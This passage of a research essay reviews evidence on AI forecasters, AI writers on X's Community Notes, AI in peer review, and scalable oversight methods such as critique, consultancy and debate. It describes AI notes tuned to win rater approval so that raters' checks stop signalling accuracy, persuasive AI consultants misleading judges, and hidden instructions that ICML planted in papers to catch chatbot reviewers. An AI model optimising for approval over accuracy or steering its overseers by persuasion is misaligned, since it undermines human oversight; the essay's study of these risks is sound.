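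The 2026 gap is too small to show which team was better. The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but the bots often won by larger margins. Nine of the ten professionals outscored every individual bot.

Other results from 2026 were similarly close. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a mid-year blog essay, reports that humans came first and second in the latest completed Metaculus Cup and an AI came third. With only about fifty questions, luck plays a large part in who wins. The essay describes the best people and the best bots as too close to tell apart. Given how fast the gap closed, bots may well have pulled ahead since then.

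Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots so the bots couldn't copy them. Copying would have made the bots look better than they were and made them less useful to combine with people. Suppose a human crowd and an AI are equally accurate, with unrelated errors that each have a variance of 100. Averaging their forecasts cuts the variance to 50. If the AI first moves halfway towards the crowd's forecast, its error variance drops to 50, so it seems much more accurate. But averaging its new forecast with the crowd's gives the human forecast three-quarters of the weight, and the variance of the result is 62.5 instead of 50.

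The same loss occurs if the people copy the AI, and hiding the professionals' forecasts does not stop them from copying it. In its analysis of the 2025 tournament, Metaculus mentions that the professionals had access to AI tools, although those it asked said learning to work as a team had helped them more. The tournaments therefore compare bots with people who may have used AI, and can't show how well the same people would forecast without it.

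### Did ChatGPT move the crowd?

Spiro looked for signs of copying in Metaculus's records. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, while 179 of the questions in the dataset were open. For each question, Spiro compared the last Community Prediction before November with the first after 1 February 2023. Spiro later put the same questions to GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro to see in which direction an AI might have moved the crowd's forecasts.

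The crowd's forecasts did move towards the models' answers (r = 0.20, p = 0.007). But the crowd could have been following the news, and the models, with training data from later years, may have known how some of the events turned out. Spiro therefore separated movement towards the models from movement towards the truth:

change in forecast = a + b × (outcome − old forecast) + c × (models' forecast − old forecast)

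The estimate for b was 0.061, clearly above zero. The estimate for c, the pull of the models, was 0.023, which could easily be due to chance (p = 0.36). If the crowd's forecast was 40% and the models' forecast was 70%, this estimate would mean the models had pulled the crowd up by 0.7 percentage points. In that example, the confidence interval runs from 0.8 points away from the models to 2.2 points towards them. If the true effect was as large as the estimate, the study had only a 23% chance of detecting it.

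The study rules out a large early effect on this crowd, but little more. Its second measurement dates from a few months after ChatGPT's launch, before most people had built it into their work. The three models Spiro used did not exist yet, and the ChatGPT of early 2023 might have given different answers. Metaculus forecasters also had little reason to defer to an AI. Across all 568 questions in the dataset, the Community Prediction had a Brier score of 0.084, while the best of the three models scored 0.161 (lower is better). If only a few people had copied an AI, the median forecast would hardly have moved.

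Spiro also reports that the variance of the Community Predictions did not change. That variance measures how forecasts differ from one question to another, so it can't show whether people forecasting the same question had moved closer together, as they did in the experiment by Lorenz and colleagues. The study also couldn't detect people doing less research unless that moved the crowd towards the models.

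Before ChatGPT, the crowd and the models overestimated probabilities on much the same topics (r = 0.87), but afterwards they did not (r = −0.28). Spiro suggests that the models had learned human biases from their training data. But there were only five topics and 60 questions from the later period, and the change could easily be due to chance (p = 0.92). The early resemblance is also weak evidence of a shared bias, because if several widely expected inventions happened to fall through, both people and models would seem to overestimate technology.

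### How alike are the models?

The errors of Spiro's three models have an average correlation of 0.77, so together the models are equivalent to only about 1.2 independent forecasters. Excluding questions whose answers the models had probably seen in training barely changed the correlation.

This correlation is weaker evidence of shared thinking than it appears. Each error is the forecast minus the outcome, so any two forecasters' errors have the outcome in common. According to Metaculus, about 70% of the questions on its main feed resolve "No". Suppose two people answer such questions by picking random numbers between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21 and the random picks have a variance of about 0.083, so the correlation between the two people's errors is

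0.21 / (0.21 + 0.083) = 0.72

These two people share no biases. The figure of 1.2 is still a fair guide to how little accuracy averaging the three models would add, but the gain may be small largely because some events are hard for anyone to predict. The correlations of 0.1 to 0.3 that Spiro cites for human forecasters come from other research and may not be comparable.

*Wisdom from Diversity* (Abels and Lenaerts, 2025) made a fairer comparison by having people and 18 models judge the same news headlines. Some headlines were real, and others had the groups swapped, so that "men" became "women" or the reverse. The study used the Q-statistic, which runs from −1 to 1 and is higher when two judges tend to be right and wrong on the same items. It averaged 0.855 between models and 0.387 between people, so the models did err together more than people did, at least on this task.

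Not all newer models have become more distinct. *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (Aitchison, Jeen and colleagues, 2026) compared five models' forecasts on 113 Metaculus questions. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Kimi K2.5 gave similar probabilities, while Grok 4 and a model the researchers had trained for forecasting differed more. The researchers then scored 101 ways of dividing five forecasts among the five models. The best combination used their own model twice and GPT-5, Gemini and Grok once each. Excluding Grok lowered the score most, although it was only the third most accurate model. Excluding GPT-5 or Gemini barely lowered the score, because other models could replace either one.

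The researchers work for a forecasting company. They chose the best combination using the same questions they scored it on, so luck may have affected the ranking. They did not publish error correlations, so we can't tell whether the correlation for newer models would be above or below Spiro's 0.77.

Metaculus's tournament supports the same conclusion. The best bot alone scored −4.51 against the professionals, and teams of two to ten bots scored around −2. Adding a third through tenth bot made no noticeable difference, and much larger teams did worse. Overlap between the bots is only part of the explanation, because each added bot had also done worse on the qualifying questions than those already on the team.

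In *The Wisdom of Deliberating AI Crowds*, Schneider and Schramm (2025) let models read each other's forecasts and reasoning before answering again. Groups of three different models improved by about 4%, though this was statistically reliable in only one of two versions of the test. Groups of three copies of one model did not improve. This fits the idea that an exchange helps when participants have something different to offer. However, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that the study did not directly measure how much the models' errors differed.

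Douven (2026), in *Wisdom of LLM Crowds*, trained a program to weight the forecasts of 15 models. The program gave more weight to models whose errors were unlike the others' (a correlation of 0.48), but its weights had almost no correlation with accuracy (−0.08). The models could not search the web, and on 94 recent questions the weighted forecast had a Brier score of 0.241, barely better than always answering 50%. A plain average did worse, at 0.313. Because the models were so poorly informed, the same weighting might not work for good forecasters.

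### People with an AI assistant

Spiro could only look for traces of AI use, but in *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned people to different AI assistants. In November 2023, the 991 participants made six forecasts for the end of December, such as how many migrants would reach Europe across the Mediterranean that month. Some could consult a GPT-4-Turbo assistant told to follow the practices of good forecasters. Others could consult one told to be overconfident and to ignore how often similar events had happened. A control group had an older, weaker chatbot that would not give forecasts.

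The biased assistant was much worse than the good one at forecasting by itself. It overestimated the number of migrants by 471%, compared with 20% for the good assistant. Yet people who used either assistant made errors about a quarter smaller than the control group's.

The researchers had expected the assistants to harm the crowd's performance by making people's forecasts more alike. The table shows their results; lower scores are better.

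| | Weak chatbot | Good assistant | Biased assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average person, all six questions | 0.89 | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| Crowd median, all six questions | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.41 |
| Average person, without the Bitcoin question | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.47 |
| Crowd median, without the Bitcoin question | 0.15 | 0.11 | 0.28 |

Neither assistant reduced the crowd's accuracy when all six questions were included. But one question asked about Bitcoin's hash rate, a measure of the network's computing power, and many people may have given Bitcoin's price instead. The true number is enormous, so the biased assistant's inflated answers happened to help. Without that question, people with the biased assistant still had lower individual error than the control group (0.47 against 0.67), but their crowd's error was almost twice as large (0.28 against 0.15). Individual and crowd accuracy also moved in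 opposite directions in the example of the 65% forecast.

Schoenegger and colleagues decided to try leaving out the question after seeing the results, and they conclude that the study shows no consistent harm to the crowd. Their description also doesn't make it fully clear whether the crowd figures are the errors of the median forecast or the median of people's errors. Only the first would show what happens when opposite errors cancel out. The good assistant did no harm on either set of questions, so any danger to the crowd seems to come from a shared bias in the advice rather than from using AI.

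The experiment doesn't show how people with AI compare with people without it, because even the control group had a chatbot. It also measured participants' forecasts but not how much research they did, so people with GPT-4-Turbo may have looked up less for themselves and still forecast better.

### What a less accurate person still adds

If bots overtake the best human forecasters, a platform might seem to have no further use for people. But a less accurate person can still improve an AI's forecast if their errors are different enough. For unbiased estimates, the best weighted average gives the person some positive weight whenever

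error correlation < AI's typical error / person's typical error

where the typical error is the standard deviation. Suppose the AI is typically off by 10 and the person by 20. The person helps as long as the correlation between their errors is below 0.5. If the errors are unrelated, the person should get 20% of the weight, and the combination has an error variance 20% lower than the AI's alone. At a correlation of 0.3, the improvement is only about 4%. A person who starts copying the AI can therefore become more accurate and add less.

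In the headline experiment, Abels and Lenaerts formed groups of eight from people, models or both. Individually, people were right about 55% of the time and models about 61%. The researchers combined each group's answers either with a plain average or with weights that a program learned from other headlines and that could differ by topic.

| Group of eight | Plain average | Learned weights |
|---|---|---|
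| People | 61.1% | 74.9% |
| Random models | 65.2% | 70.1% |
| People and random models | 64.1% | 77.7% |
| Top-ranked models | 65.4% | 75.2% |
| People and top-ranked models | 67.8% | 81.3% |

When forecasts were simply averaged, replacing some of the random models with people slightly lowered accuracy. With learned weights, the mixed groups did best, and people alone beat the random models. To learn such weights, a platform would need a record of how each person had done on similar questions, which occasional visitors don't have.

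The people in this study gave their answers for an earlier experiment, before the researchers brought in the models. The results therefore show how much people can add when they haven't seen the AI's answers, but not whether they would still add as much after seeing them.

*Robust Human-AI Complementarity under Uncertainty* (Byun and Wilder, 2026) directly measured how much people's errors overlap with those of GPT-5-generation models. When both predicted the results of 43 social science experiments, their errors had a correlation of 0.216. The people were more accurate than the model, and adding its predictions to theirs cut their error by about 3% after a statistical correction. Telling the model to argue against the obvious answer made it less accurate but more useful, because its errors differed more from people's. The correlation fell to −0.338, and the reduction in error rose to about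 6%. Such instructions seldom worked this well, and this was the only case in which the correlation became negative.

Byun and Wilder found a correlation of 0.963 between human and AI errors on a set of forecasting questions. This figure deserves little weight, though taken at face value it would leave people almost nothing to add. Both sets of errors are measured against the same outcomes, which inflates the correlation. In addition, the people's average squared error was 0.514, about twice what they would have got by always answering 50%. Errors that large suggest a problem with the data or an unusual selection of forecasts.

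### Will people keep looking things up?

People can add something different only if they still do their own research. The Astral Codex Ten essay describes an AI forecast that took five minutes, cost $8 and cited 212 sources. Hiring a team of top human forecasters for the same question would take weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars.

In prediction markets, for example, cheap AI forecasts could discourage research. Traders buy contracts that pay a dollar if an event happens, so they profit from information that the price doesn't yet reflect. Suppose a trader spends 20 dollars' worth of time on research and finds that an event has a 70% chance. If the price is 60 cents, 500 contracts bring an expected profit of 50 dollars before the cost of the research. If bots have already read the same news and pushed the price to 69 cents, the expected profit is 5 dollars, and the research isn't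 worth doing. Facts that bots can't find online, such as what an official says on the phone, would keep their value, so AI forecasts might shift people towards first-hand information instead of driving them away.

The essay's author expects bots to take over most of the profits that skilled people now make on these markets. One bot owner told the author that an AI had turned $35 into $2 million on the market Kalshi in seven months, and had by then taken all the easy profits. This anecdote about profits doesn't show that human traders have left or do less research.

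The tournament figures don't show whether AI crowds out human forecasters either. The number of bots rose from 96 in the second quarter of 2025 to 173 in early 2026, but the number of professionals stayed at ten because Metaculus chose them. Spiro's dataset includes only questions with at least 20 forecasters, and the study did not track how many people took part over time. A platform could test for crowding out by showing an AI forecast on randomly chosen questions, hiding it on others, and comparing how many people forecast, how many sources they open and how many new facts they post.

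A fall in volunteers' research would matter most if the AI's forecasts depended on it. Current information does seem to matter. Douven's models, which had no web access, made errors about twice as large as those of the prediction market Manifold, even when Douven compared them with market prices from around the time the models' training data ended. But bots that search the web can get most of their information from journalists and official statistics rather than from other forecasters. When Schneider and Schramm gave their models summaries of the facts in forecasters' Metaculus comments, accuracy did not reliably improve. The summaries may have lost useful detail, but if the result holds up, bots could manage without the volunteers' research as long as someone else kept reporting the news.

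## What happened when AI joined Community Notes and peer review?

Community Notes, the volunteer fact-checking programme on the social network X, provides better evidence on whether volunteers stay after AI joins them, which the forecasting studies did not track. Its volunteers can leave whenever they like, and X publishes data on every note and rating.

Volunteers write short notes about posts they think are misleading, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to all its users only if people who usually disagree both approve of it. Li, De and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs*, describe the equation that an algorithm fits to the ratings to find such notes:

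rating = overall average + rater's leniency + note's helpfulness + (rater's viewpoint × note's viewpoint)

The algorithm infers each rater's viewpoint from past ratings. In practice, this viewpoint mostly reflects whether the rater leans left or right. Suppose 90 left-leaning raters approve a note and ten right-leaning raters reject it. A simple average would give the note 90% approval, but the algorithm attributes most of the disagreement to viewpoint, so the note scores roughly as if half of a balanced group had approved it. A note that scores at least 0.4 for helpfulness becomes a "helpful note", and X displays it under the post.

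*Threats to the sustainability of Community Notes on X* (Arjmandi-Lari, Mantzarlis and Stafford, 2025) reports that about one in ten notes gets that far, and that most of the others never get enough ratings for a verdict.

AI systems began writing notes in September 2025. X labels these notes and lets an AI writer submit more if people have rated its earlier ones well. Only people can rate notes, so human raters still decide which notes X displays.

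Li and colleagues, whose team included X staff, had asked whether volunteers would stay motivated once AI was producing well-researched notes in bulk. They worried that people would lose their sense of ownership, which could leave fewer writers and perhaps fewer raters. They also warned that AI might write more notes than people could rate, or learn to write notes that persuade raters without being accurate.

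### Did people write fewer notes?

The most reassuring evidence comes from R Street Institute's *AI Writers on Community Notes*, a think-tank study of the first seven months of AI participation. It concludes that AI added to the supply of notes and did not appear to displace human writers. Human volunteers wrote roughly 54,000 to 70,000 notes a month between September 2025 and March 2026, while AI output rose from 93 notes in September to 8,109 in February.

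But AI wrote only 7.4% of the notes in that period, and most of its growth came later. *Grok, is this true* (2026), by Indicator, a news site that covers online deception, reported that AI's share of helpful notes rose from 11% in December to about 18% in early January. Indicator also reported that eight AI accounts wrote 50.3% of helpful notes in the first three weeks of May. The site's tracker, *Helpful Community Notes on X, by type of author*, shows a peak of 59% on 5 May, including notes that people and AI wrote together.

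In *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling Community Notes* (Miller, Baxter and colleagues, 2026), X's own team reports that a single AI system it had built was producing 52% of all helpful notes by June. The team also reports that helpful notes per day rose by 86% between 1 September 2025 and 20 September 2026.

These two figures give an estimate of how the number of helpful human notes changed. The starting date was the day before X admitted the first AI writer, so people wrote all the helpful notes in the baseline. If that baseline is 100, the total a year later is 186. If X's AI writer still had its June share of 52%, it wrote about 97 of those and everyone else wrote about 89. Some of the 89 came from other AI writers, so helpful human notes would have fallen by at least a tenth.

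The calculation combines a share from June with a total from September, and the share may have changed in between. Human helpful notes could have held steady at 100 only if all AI writers together produced no more than 46% of the September total, which would have required their share to fall over the summer.

The number of helpful notes from people can fall even if they write as many notes as before, because fewer may be approved. A rough comparison suggests that this happened. In June, X's AI writer submitted notes on about 40,000 posts, and its notes were rated helpful on about 3,600 of them. Miller and colleagues say that it wrote 41% of all proposed notes and 52% of helpful ones, which implies the following totals for everyone else.

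| | People, September 2025 to March 2026 | Everyone except X's AI writer, June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Notes written per day | about 1,920 | about 2,060 |
| Helpful notes per day | about 170 | about 120 |
| Share of notes that became helpful | 8.9% | about 6% |

The first column comes from R Street's totals. The June figures include notes by other AI writers, and they are slightly too low because X's AI writer sometimes submitted two notes on the same post. Still, writers other than X's AI seem to have proposed about as many notes as people had before, but about 30% fewer of their notes reached helpful status.

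This comparison therefore gives little sign of crowding out among writers. People were apparently still writing. What they lost was space on the site.

### A decline that began earlier

Even if human notes did less well in 2026, AI writers may not be the reason. Indicator (2025) reported that the number of notes fell by 26% in the first ten months of 2025 compared with the same months of 2024, and that the number of people writing at least one note a month fell by 8.4% on average. AI writers were active in only the last two of those months and wrote very little in the first of the two.

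Other signs of decline began earlier. The share of notes rated helpful has mostly fallen since May 2024, according to Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues. New writers also became less likely to continue. Indicator reported that 67% of those who started in January 2024 wrote another note within four months, compared with 54% of those who started in February 2025. Mantzarlis works on both the academic study and Indicator's reporting, so the two are not independent.

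Human output had been falling before AI writers arrived, and R Street's steady monthly totals show no clear further decline during the AI writers' first seven months. If anything, the earlier decline makes those totals look better, but they do not show what people would have done without the AI writers.

AI may also have drawn volunteers away by answering users' questions directly. In March 2025 X let users summon its chatbot, Grok, by tagging it in a reply, and many began asking it whether posts were true. Indicator describes a working paper by Yingxin Zhou and Jingbo Hou, who used data from the three months before Grok's introduction to project how Community Notes would have developed without it. Over the next three months, requests for notes, active contributors, notes and ratings all fell below the projection. Three months is a short period to project from, especially for a programme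 that was already losing people. But the effect is plausible, because someone who gets an answer from a chatbot in a minute has less reason to request or write a note.

### Do unpublished writers give up?

The designers worried about human writers' motivation, which AI could reduce by making their notes less likely to be published. To test whether publication matters to newcomers, Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues compared people whose first note scored just above the 0.4 threshold for publication with people whose first note scored just below it. Notes this close to the threshold should be similar in quality, so a difference in what the two groups did next would probably come from publication itself.

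About 69% of newcomers just below the publication threshold went on to write another note. In the newer data, publication raised that share by an estimated 9.6 percentage points, but the effect is uncertain because the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 3.3 points to a rise of 23.5. An earlier version of the analysis, which Indicator reported in 2025, found that publication made newcomers 5% more likely to continue.

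If missing publication lowers a newcomer's chance of continuing by 9.6 points, and AI causes 5% of newcomers to miss out, the share who continue would fall by only about half a point. Most notes go unpublished, so publication can't be what keeps most volunteers writing. The test provides little evidence about long-standing volunteers, who might care more when their success rate drops after years of work. The most active 1% of writers have produced 36% of helpful notes since 2024, so losing a few of them would matter more than losing many newcomers.

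Another hint comes from May 2025, when X accidentally stopped displaying notes for a short time and the number of contributors fell to 57% of its usual level. More than half kept contributing while nobody outside the programme could see their work, although some of them may not have noticed.

### Posts with only an AI note

Of the posts that had a helpful note in June 2026, 42% had notes from AI writers only, 30% from people only, and 28% from both. These figures count every note proposed on those posts, including notes that never reached helpful status.

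Miller and colleagues take the 42% as evidence that AI extends the programme's reach. They think volunteers saw the AI's note, found it good enough and decided not to write their own. If so, volunteers could spend their time on other posts, a kind of delegation that the engineer in the earlier example might defend.

But the same explanation also describes displacement. A volunteer who would have researched the post and written a note now reads the AI's note instead. The programme loses a second account of the facts, which might have used different sources or disagreed with the first. X's AI writer is often early enough for this to happen. On posts where it and someone else both proposed notes that stayed up, its note came first 60% of the time.

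A third possibility is that nobody would have written about many of these posts. X's AI writer searches through hundreds of thousands of posts a month, far more than volunteers could read. But its largest feed also included 73% of the posts on which people had written a helpful note, so its searches aren't limited to posts that people miss.

The growth figures give some support to the idea that AI mostly added notes. If the number of posts with a helpful note also rose from 100 to 186, and the June shares held, people proposed a note on 58% of them, or 108, slightly more than the original 100. But on many of those posts, the note X displayed came from an AI.

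X could measure how much AI writers displace human ones by hiding a random selection of posts from the AI writers for a day. If people wrote notes on 20% of the hidden posts but on only 15% of the others, AI would be discouraging a quarter of the notes people would otherwise write. Li and Bakker, who ran their own AI writer on X, point out that researchers can't randomly assign posts to volunteers on a live platform, but X could decide which posts its AI writers see.

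### Do raters notice when an AI note is wrong?

Raters are the human check on AI notes, so their judgment matters more for oversight than the number of human writers. They seem to like what AI writes. Among notes that received a verdict in R Street's data, 88.8% of AI notes were rated helpful, compared with 68.5% of human notes.

That comparison mixes different posts. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (Li and Bakker, 2026) compared AI and human notes on the same posts between November 2025 and January 2026. The study's AI writer searched the web and X for evidence, decided whether a post needed a note, and wrote 1,614 notes. People wrote 1,332 notes on those posts, and the study compared the two groups using 108,169 ratings. The table shows the average share of "helpful" ratings for each kind of note.

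| Raters | AI notes | Human notes |
|---|---|---|
| Left-leaning | 80% | 68% |
| Neutral | 90% | 77% |
| Right-leaning | 73% | 67% |

Despite these ratings, only 13% of the AI notes earned "helpful" status, compared with 18% of the human ones. X gave AI writers access to a post only after enough users had flagged it, so their notes usually arrived later and collected fewer ratings, and the algorithm gives lower scores to notes with few ratings. When Li and Bakker compared only AI and human notes written within an hour of each other, the success rates were similar (22% and 23%).

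The preference for AI notes was also weaker when the same person rated both an AI note and a human note on the same post. These raters gave both notes the same rating 71% of the time, preferred the AI note 16% of the time and preferred the human note 13% of the time. Part of the gap in the table may therefore reflect who rated which notes.

None of this shows that raters can tell whether an AI note is accurate. Li and Bakker measured how helpful people found the notes, and nobody independently checked whether the notes were true. Raters can give reasons for their ratings, and among those who criticized a note, about the same share called it incorrect whether an AI (24%) or a human (23%) wrote it. This could mean that AI notes contain fewer errors and raters catch most of them while also flagging some accurate notes, or that AI notes contain more errors and raters miss many of them.

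Raters were more likely to say that AI notes cited good sources and less likely to call the notes biased. On average, the sources did come from outlets with better reputations for accuracy. But a note can cite Reuters and misreport the article. A rater would have to open the link to find out, and X doesn't record whether raters do.

Raters do catch one kind of AI mistake, which is adding a note to a post that doesn't need one. They gave this reason in 37% of critical ratings of AI notes, compared with 26% for human notes, often because the AI had corrected a joke or an opinion. Anyone who understands the post can spot this mistake without doing research.

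Some evidence suggests that the system approved accurate notes before AI joined it. Arjmandi-Lari and colleagues mention a study in which medical professionals judged 97% of 205 notes about COVID-19 to be accurate. But people wrote those notes, and an AI that has learned what raters like could make different mistakes.

X's AI writer relies on predicting ratings. Its developers trained one of its models on notes that people had found helpful. Other models discard drafts that seem unlikely to win approval, and another withdraws notes whose early ratings look bad. These steps save raters' time, but they also change which errors reach raters. Suppose an AI drafts 1,000 notes and 100 are wrong. Raters would spot 60 of the errors and miss 40. A filter that predicted the ratings perfectly would remove those 60. Raters would then see 940 notes and approve all 40 that are wrong.

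In this example, readers see the same 40 wrong notes with or without the filter. But the filter removes every note the raters would have rejected, so their catch rate falls from 60% to zero even though they are as careful as ever, and their approval stops being a useful sign of accuracy. Real filters are far less precise, but the effect grows as they improve. To measure it, experts would have to check a random sample of notes and see how people had rated the wrong ones.

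### When volunteers edit the AI's draft

In February 2026 X introduced collaborative notes, which people and AI write together. A trusted volunteer flags a post, Grok drafts a note, others rate the draft and suggest changes, and Grok can then revise it. In *How Human Feedback Shapes AI-generated Community Notes*, De, Slaughter and colleagues (2026) studied 19,146 versions of these notes on 10,600 posts, along with 211,850 ratings and suggestions.

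About 40% of people's suggestions on the drafts challenged a claim, 16% asked for more context, and about 5% objected to using AI at all. The final versions scored better than the first drafts, especially after several rounds of revision.

Even so, only 1.8% of collaborative notes reached helpful status, compared with 14.1% of notes written by AI alone and 9.0% of those written by people alone. One reason is that few people took part. The typical collaborative note had five raters, while the typical human note had 23 and the typical AI note 12. Only 41% of those who rated a first version came back to rate the second. Suggesting a change could be less rewarding than writing a note, because someone else may reject the change and the text will soon change again. De and colleagues did not ask people why they stayed away, so they can't confirm this.

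The posts may also have been harder or less visible. About three-quarters had no other note from a person or an AI. The low success rate is therefore not evidence that collaboration makes notes worse. It does show that a design that depends on human corrections can run short of people to make them.

### Peer review, where AI does the judging

People still did the judging on Community Notes, but AI has taken over some of it in scientific peer review, at first without permission. Large machine-learning conferences ask several researchers to review and score each paper, and an organiser uses their assessments to decide whether to accept it. The reviewers are unpaid and often overloaded, and they can now ask a chatbot to write the review.

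*Monitoring AI-Modified Content at Scale* (Weixin Liang and colleagues, 2024) estimates that AI wrote or substantially changed between 6.5% and 16.9% of the text in peer reviews at four conferences held after ChatGPT's release. The estimate is based on how often the reviews used words that chatbots favour. The share was higher in reviews submitted close to the deadline and among reviewers who were less likely to answer authors' replies. This pattern fits reviewers using AI to save effort, although busy reviewers might also have written short, careless reviews without it.

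By late 2025 some reviewers were having AI write their entire reviews. Pangram Labs, which makes software for detecting AI text, classified 21% of the reviews for the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) as fully AI-generated. The detector can make mistakes, and a share of reviews is not directly comparable with Liang's share of text. But reviewers who submit a chatbot's review as their own go further than the social loafers in the inspection experiments, who still did part of the work.

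AI-generated reviews are also somewhat less independent of one another. If each paper has four reviews and 21% of all reviews are AI-generated and spread at random, about 61% of papers would have at least one AI-generated review, and about 20% would have two or more. An organiser who sees two reviews raise the same objection would normally take it more seriously, but the second adds little if both came from similar models. Liang and colleagues found that reviews resembling the others on the same paper tended to contain more AI text. Those reviews were similar in wording, and may or may not also share errors.

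AI use may also affect which papers conferences accept. Giuseppe Russo Latona and colleagues (2024) estimated in *The AI Review Lottery* that reviewers used AI for at least 15.8% of reviews at ICLR 2024. When they paired AI-assisted and unassisted reviews of the same paper, the AI-assisted review gave the higher score in 53.4% of pairs. Borderline papers were 4.9 percentage points more likely to be accepted if they had an AI-assisted review. The researchers matched similar papers but could not randomly assign AI use, so these differences could arise because reviewers who use AI are more generous.

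### Feedback for reviewers, and official AI reviews

A randomised trial at ICLR 2025 used AI to prompt reviewers to improve their own reviews. In *Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?*, Nitya Thakkar and colleagues (2025) built a system that read finished reviews and pointed out vague comments, rude remarks and possible misunderstandings of the paper. It left the judgment of the paper to the reviewer, who could ignore the feedback. The researchers sent feedback on more than 20,000 randomly chosen reviews.

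About 27% of the reviewers who received AI feedback revised their reviews, adding 80 words on average. Researchers who did not know which reviews had been revised usually found the revised ones more informative. Reviewers in the feedback group also had longer discussions with authors, so the AI seems to have increased their participation. The feedback had no statistically significant effect on whether papers were accepted.

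The average increase of 80 words covers only the reviewers who chose to revise. If the others changed nothing, the average across everyone who received feedback would be about 22 words. Reviewers who write more also don't necessarily find more errors. "Please explain why you chose this dataset" is more useful to an author than "the experiments are weak", but both reviewers may have missed the same mistake in a proof.

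For its 2026 edition, the AAAI conference, a large general AI meeting, went further and gave every main-track paper that reached full review a labelled AI review alongside the human ones. The AI reviews included no score or recommendation. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026), the organisers' report, found that authors and reviewers who answered a survey preferred the AI reviews to human ones on several points, including technical accuracy. Authors can be good judges of whether a criticism of their own paper is correct, but they are less likely to report an error that every reviewer missed. Because all the papers received an AI review, there was also no comparison group to show whether the AI reviews led human reviewers to write less or read less carefully.

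Rules against AI do not guarantee human effort either. The International Conference on Machine Learning banned some of its 2026 reviewers from using AI. To detect violations, it hid instructions in the papers that would make a chatbot insert telltale phrases into a review. It rejected 497 papers because a reviewer linked to them had broken the ban. This method catches reviewers who paste a paper into a chatbot and don't read the result carefully, so it can't show how many used AI more discreetly.

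The trial and the AAAI survey show how review length changed and what people thought of the reviews, but neither shows what share of errors human reviewers catch. Measuring that would require papers with known errors. Sara Schroter and colleagues (2008) used such papers in *What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?* They sent reviewers for the medical journal BMJ papers with nine major errors planted in each. Without training, the reviewers found fewer than three on average. A conference could repeat that experiment, show an AI review to a random half of the reviewers, and compare how many errors each half found that the AI had missed.

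## Can oversight of advanced AI rely on human judges?

Reviewers for the BMJ know enough medicine to recognise a planted error once they notice it, but people who check advanced AI may not know enough to recognise its errors. Researchers in scalable oversight therefore look for methods that let people judge the work of AI systems more capable than themselves. Developers can use those judgments to train the systems or to decide which answers to trust. The table shows four methods and what each needs from the judge.

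| Method | What the judge does | What the judge must contribute independently |
|---|---|---|
| Rating | Scores an AI's answers | A view of what is correct, apart from how convincing the answer sounds |
| AI critique | Reads an AI's list of flaws, then rates the answer | A check of each criticism, and a search for flaws the AI missed |
| Consultancy | Questions one AI that argues for an answer | Questions that bring out evidence against that answer |
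| Debate | Reads two AIs arguing for opposite answers, then picks one | A verdict based on the arguments, not on a guess about which answer the AI really favours |

Debate, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, demands less of the judge than consultancy does, because each AI has a reason to expose the other's errors. The method assumes that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. It also works better if the two AIs have different weaknesses. If both are copies of one model with the same blind spot, neither will point out an error there to the judge.

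Consultancy is the closest of the four to everyday use. As *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) points out, a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in much the same position as a consultancy judge.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) notes that most scalable oversight methods split a hard task into smaller ones and assume that a single person can judge each correctly. But experts may disagree about some of these judgments, such as how much an experiment reveals about whether a model is deceiving its developers.

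### When the judge sees an AI's assessment

A judge who reads an AI's critique may simply adopt it. Google DeepMind warns in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) that raters might always defer to an AI assistant that gives them the answer with a persuasive explanation. People may also add little to an AI's critiques. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report in *Human-AI Complementarity* that OpenAI's CriticGPT, an early critique system, outperformed individual people, but people working with it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

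Jain and colleagues tested which parts of an AI's assessment cause the problem. Online workers judged whether sentences from a chatbot's answers were accurate, and different groups saw different parts of a fact-checking AI's assessment. The main analysis covered the 280 sentences about which the fact-checking AI was least confident. The AI judged roughly 60% of them correctly.

Without help, people were right on 71.3% of the sentences that the AI judged correctly and 61.5% of those it got wrong. Showing them the AI's evidence, reasoning and verdict raised their accuracy to 86% where the AI was right but significantly lowered it where the AI was wrong, so their overall accuracy did not reliably change. Showing them only search results and quotations raised their accuracy to 79.3% where the AI was right and left it about the same, at 64.0%, where the AI was wrong.

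In a later round, when the raters had more practice and were better at the task without help, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy. The full assessment with the AI's stated confidence made them less accurate than people working alone.

### Questioning a single adviser

Early experiments on consultancy used an adviser that was wrong half the time. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) asked people about science-fiction stories they weren't allowed to read. An AI that had the story argued for whichever of two answers the researchers had assigned to it. It could quote the story, and a program marked the quotations that were genuine.

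Judges who read or took part in these consultations were right 78% of the time, compared with 60% for people who saw only the question and the answers. The judges did much worse when the consultant defended the wrong answer. Their most common mistake was failing to get the consultant to reveal the key passages.

Khan and colleagues also made the consultants more persuasive, for example by having them write several arguments and use the most convincing one. This lowered the judge's accuracy because it helped the consultants more when they defended wrong answers. The judge in that test was an AI, GPT-4-Turbo, so the result doesn't show that more persuasive consultants mislead people more.

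In practice, people usually consult an AI that chooses its own answer and is right more often than not. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, recreated that situation in two studies. In the first, 192 participants each answered four two-choice questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language.

Participants first gave their own guess and were right 55% of the time. They then questioned GPT-3.5, which the researchers described as right most of the time but not always. GPT-3.5 had answered exactly three of each person's four questions correctly when asked directly beforehand. Participants could not look anything up. The split in the table follows from the totals Recchia and colleagues report.

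| | Model right (576 answers) | Model wrong (192 answers) | All 768 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
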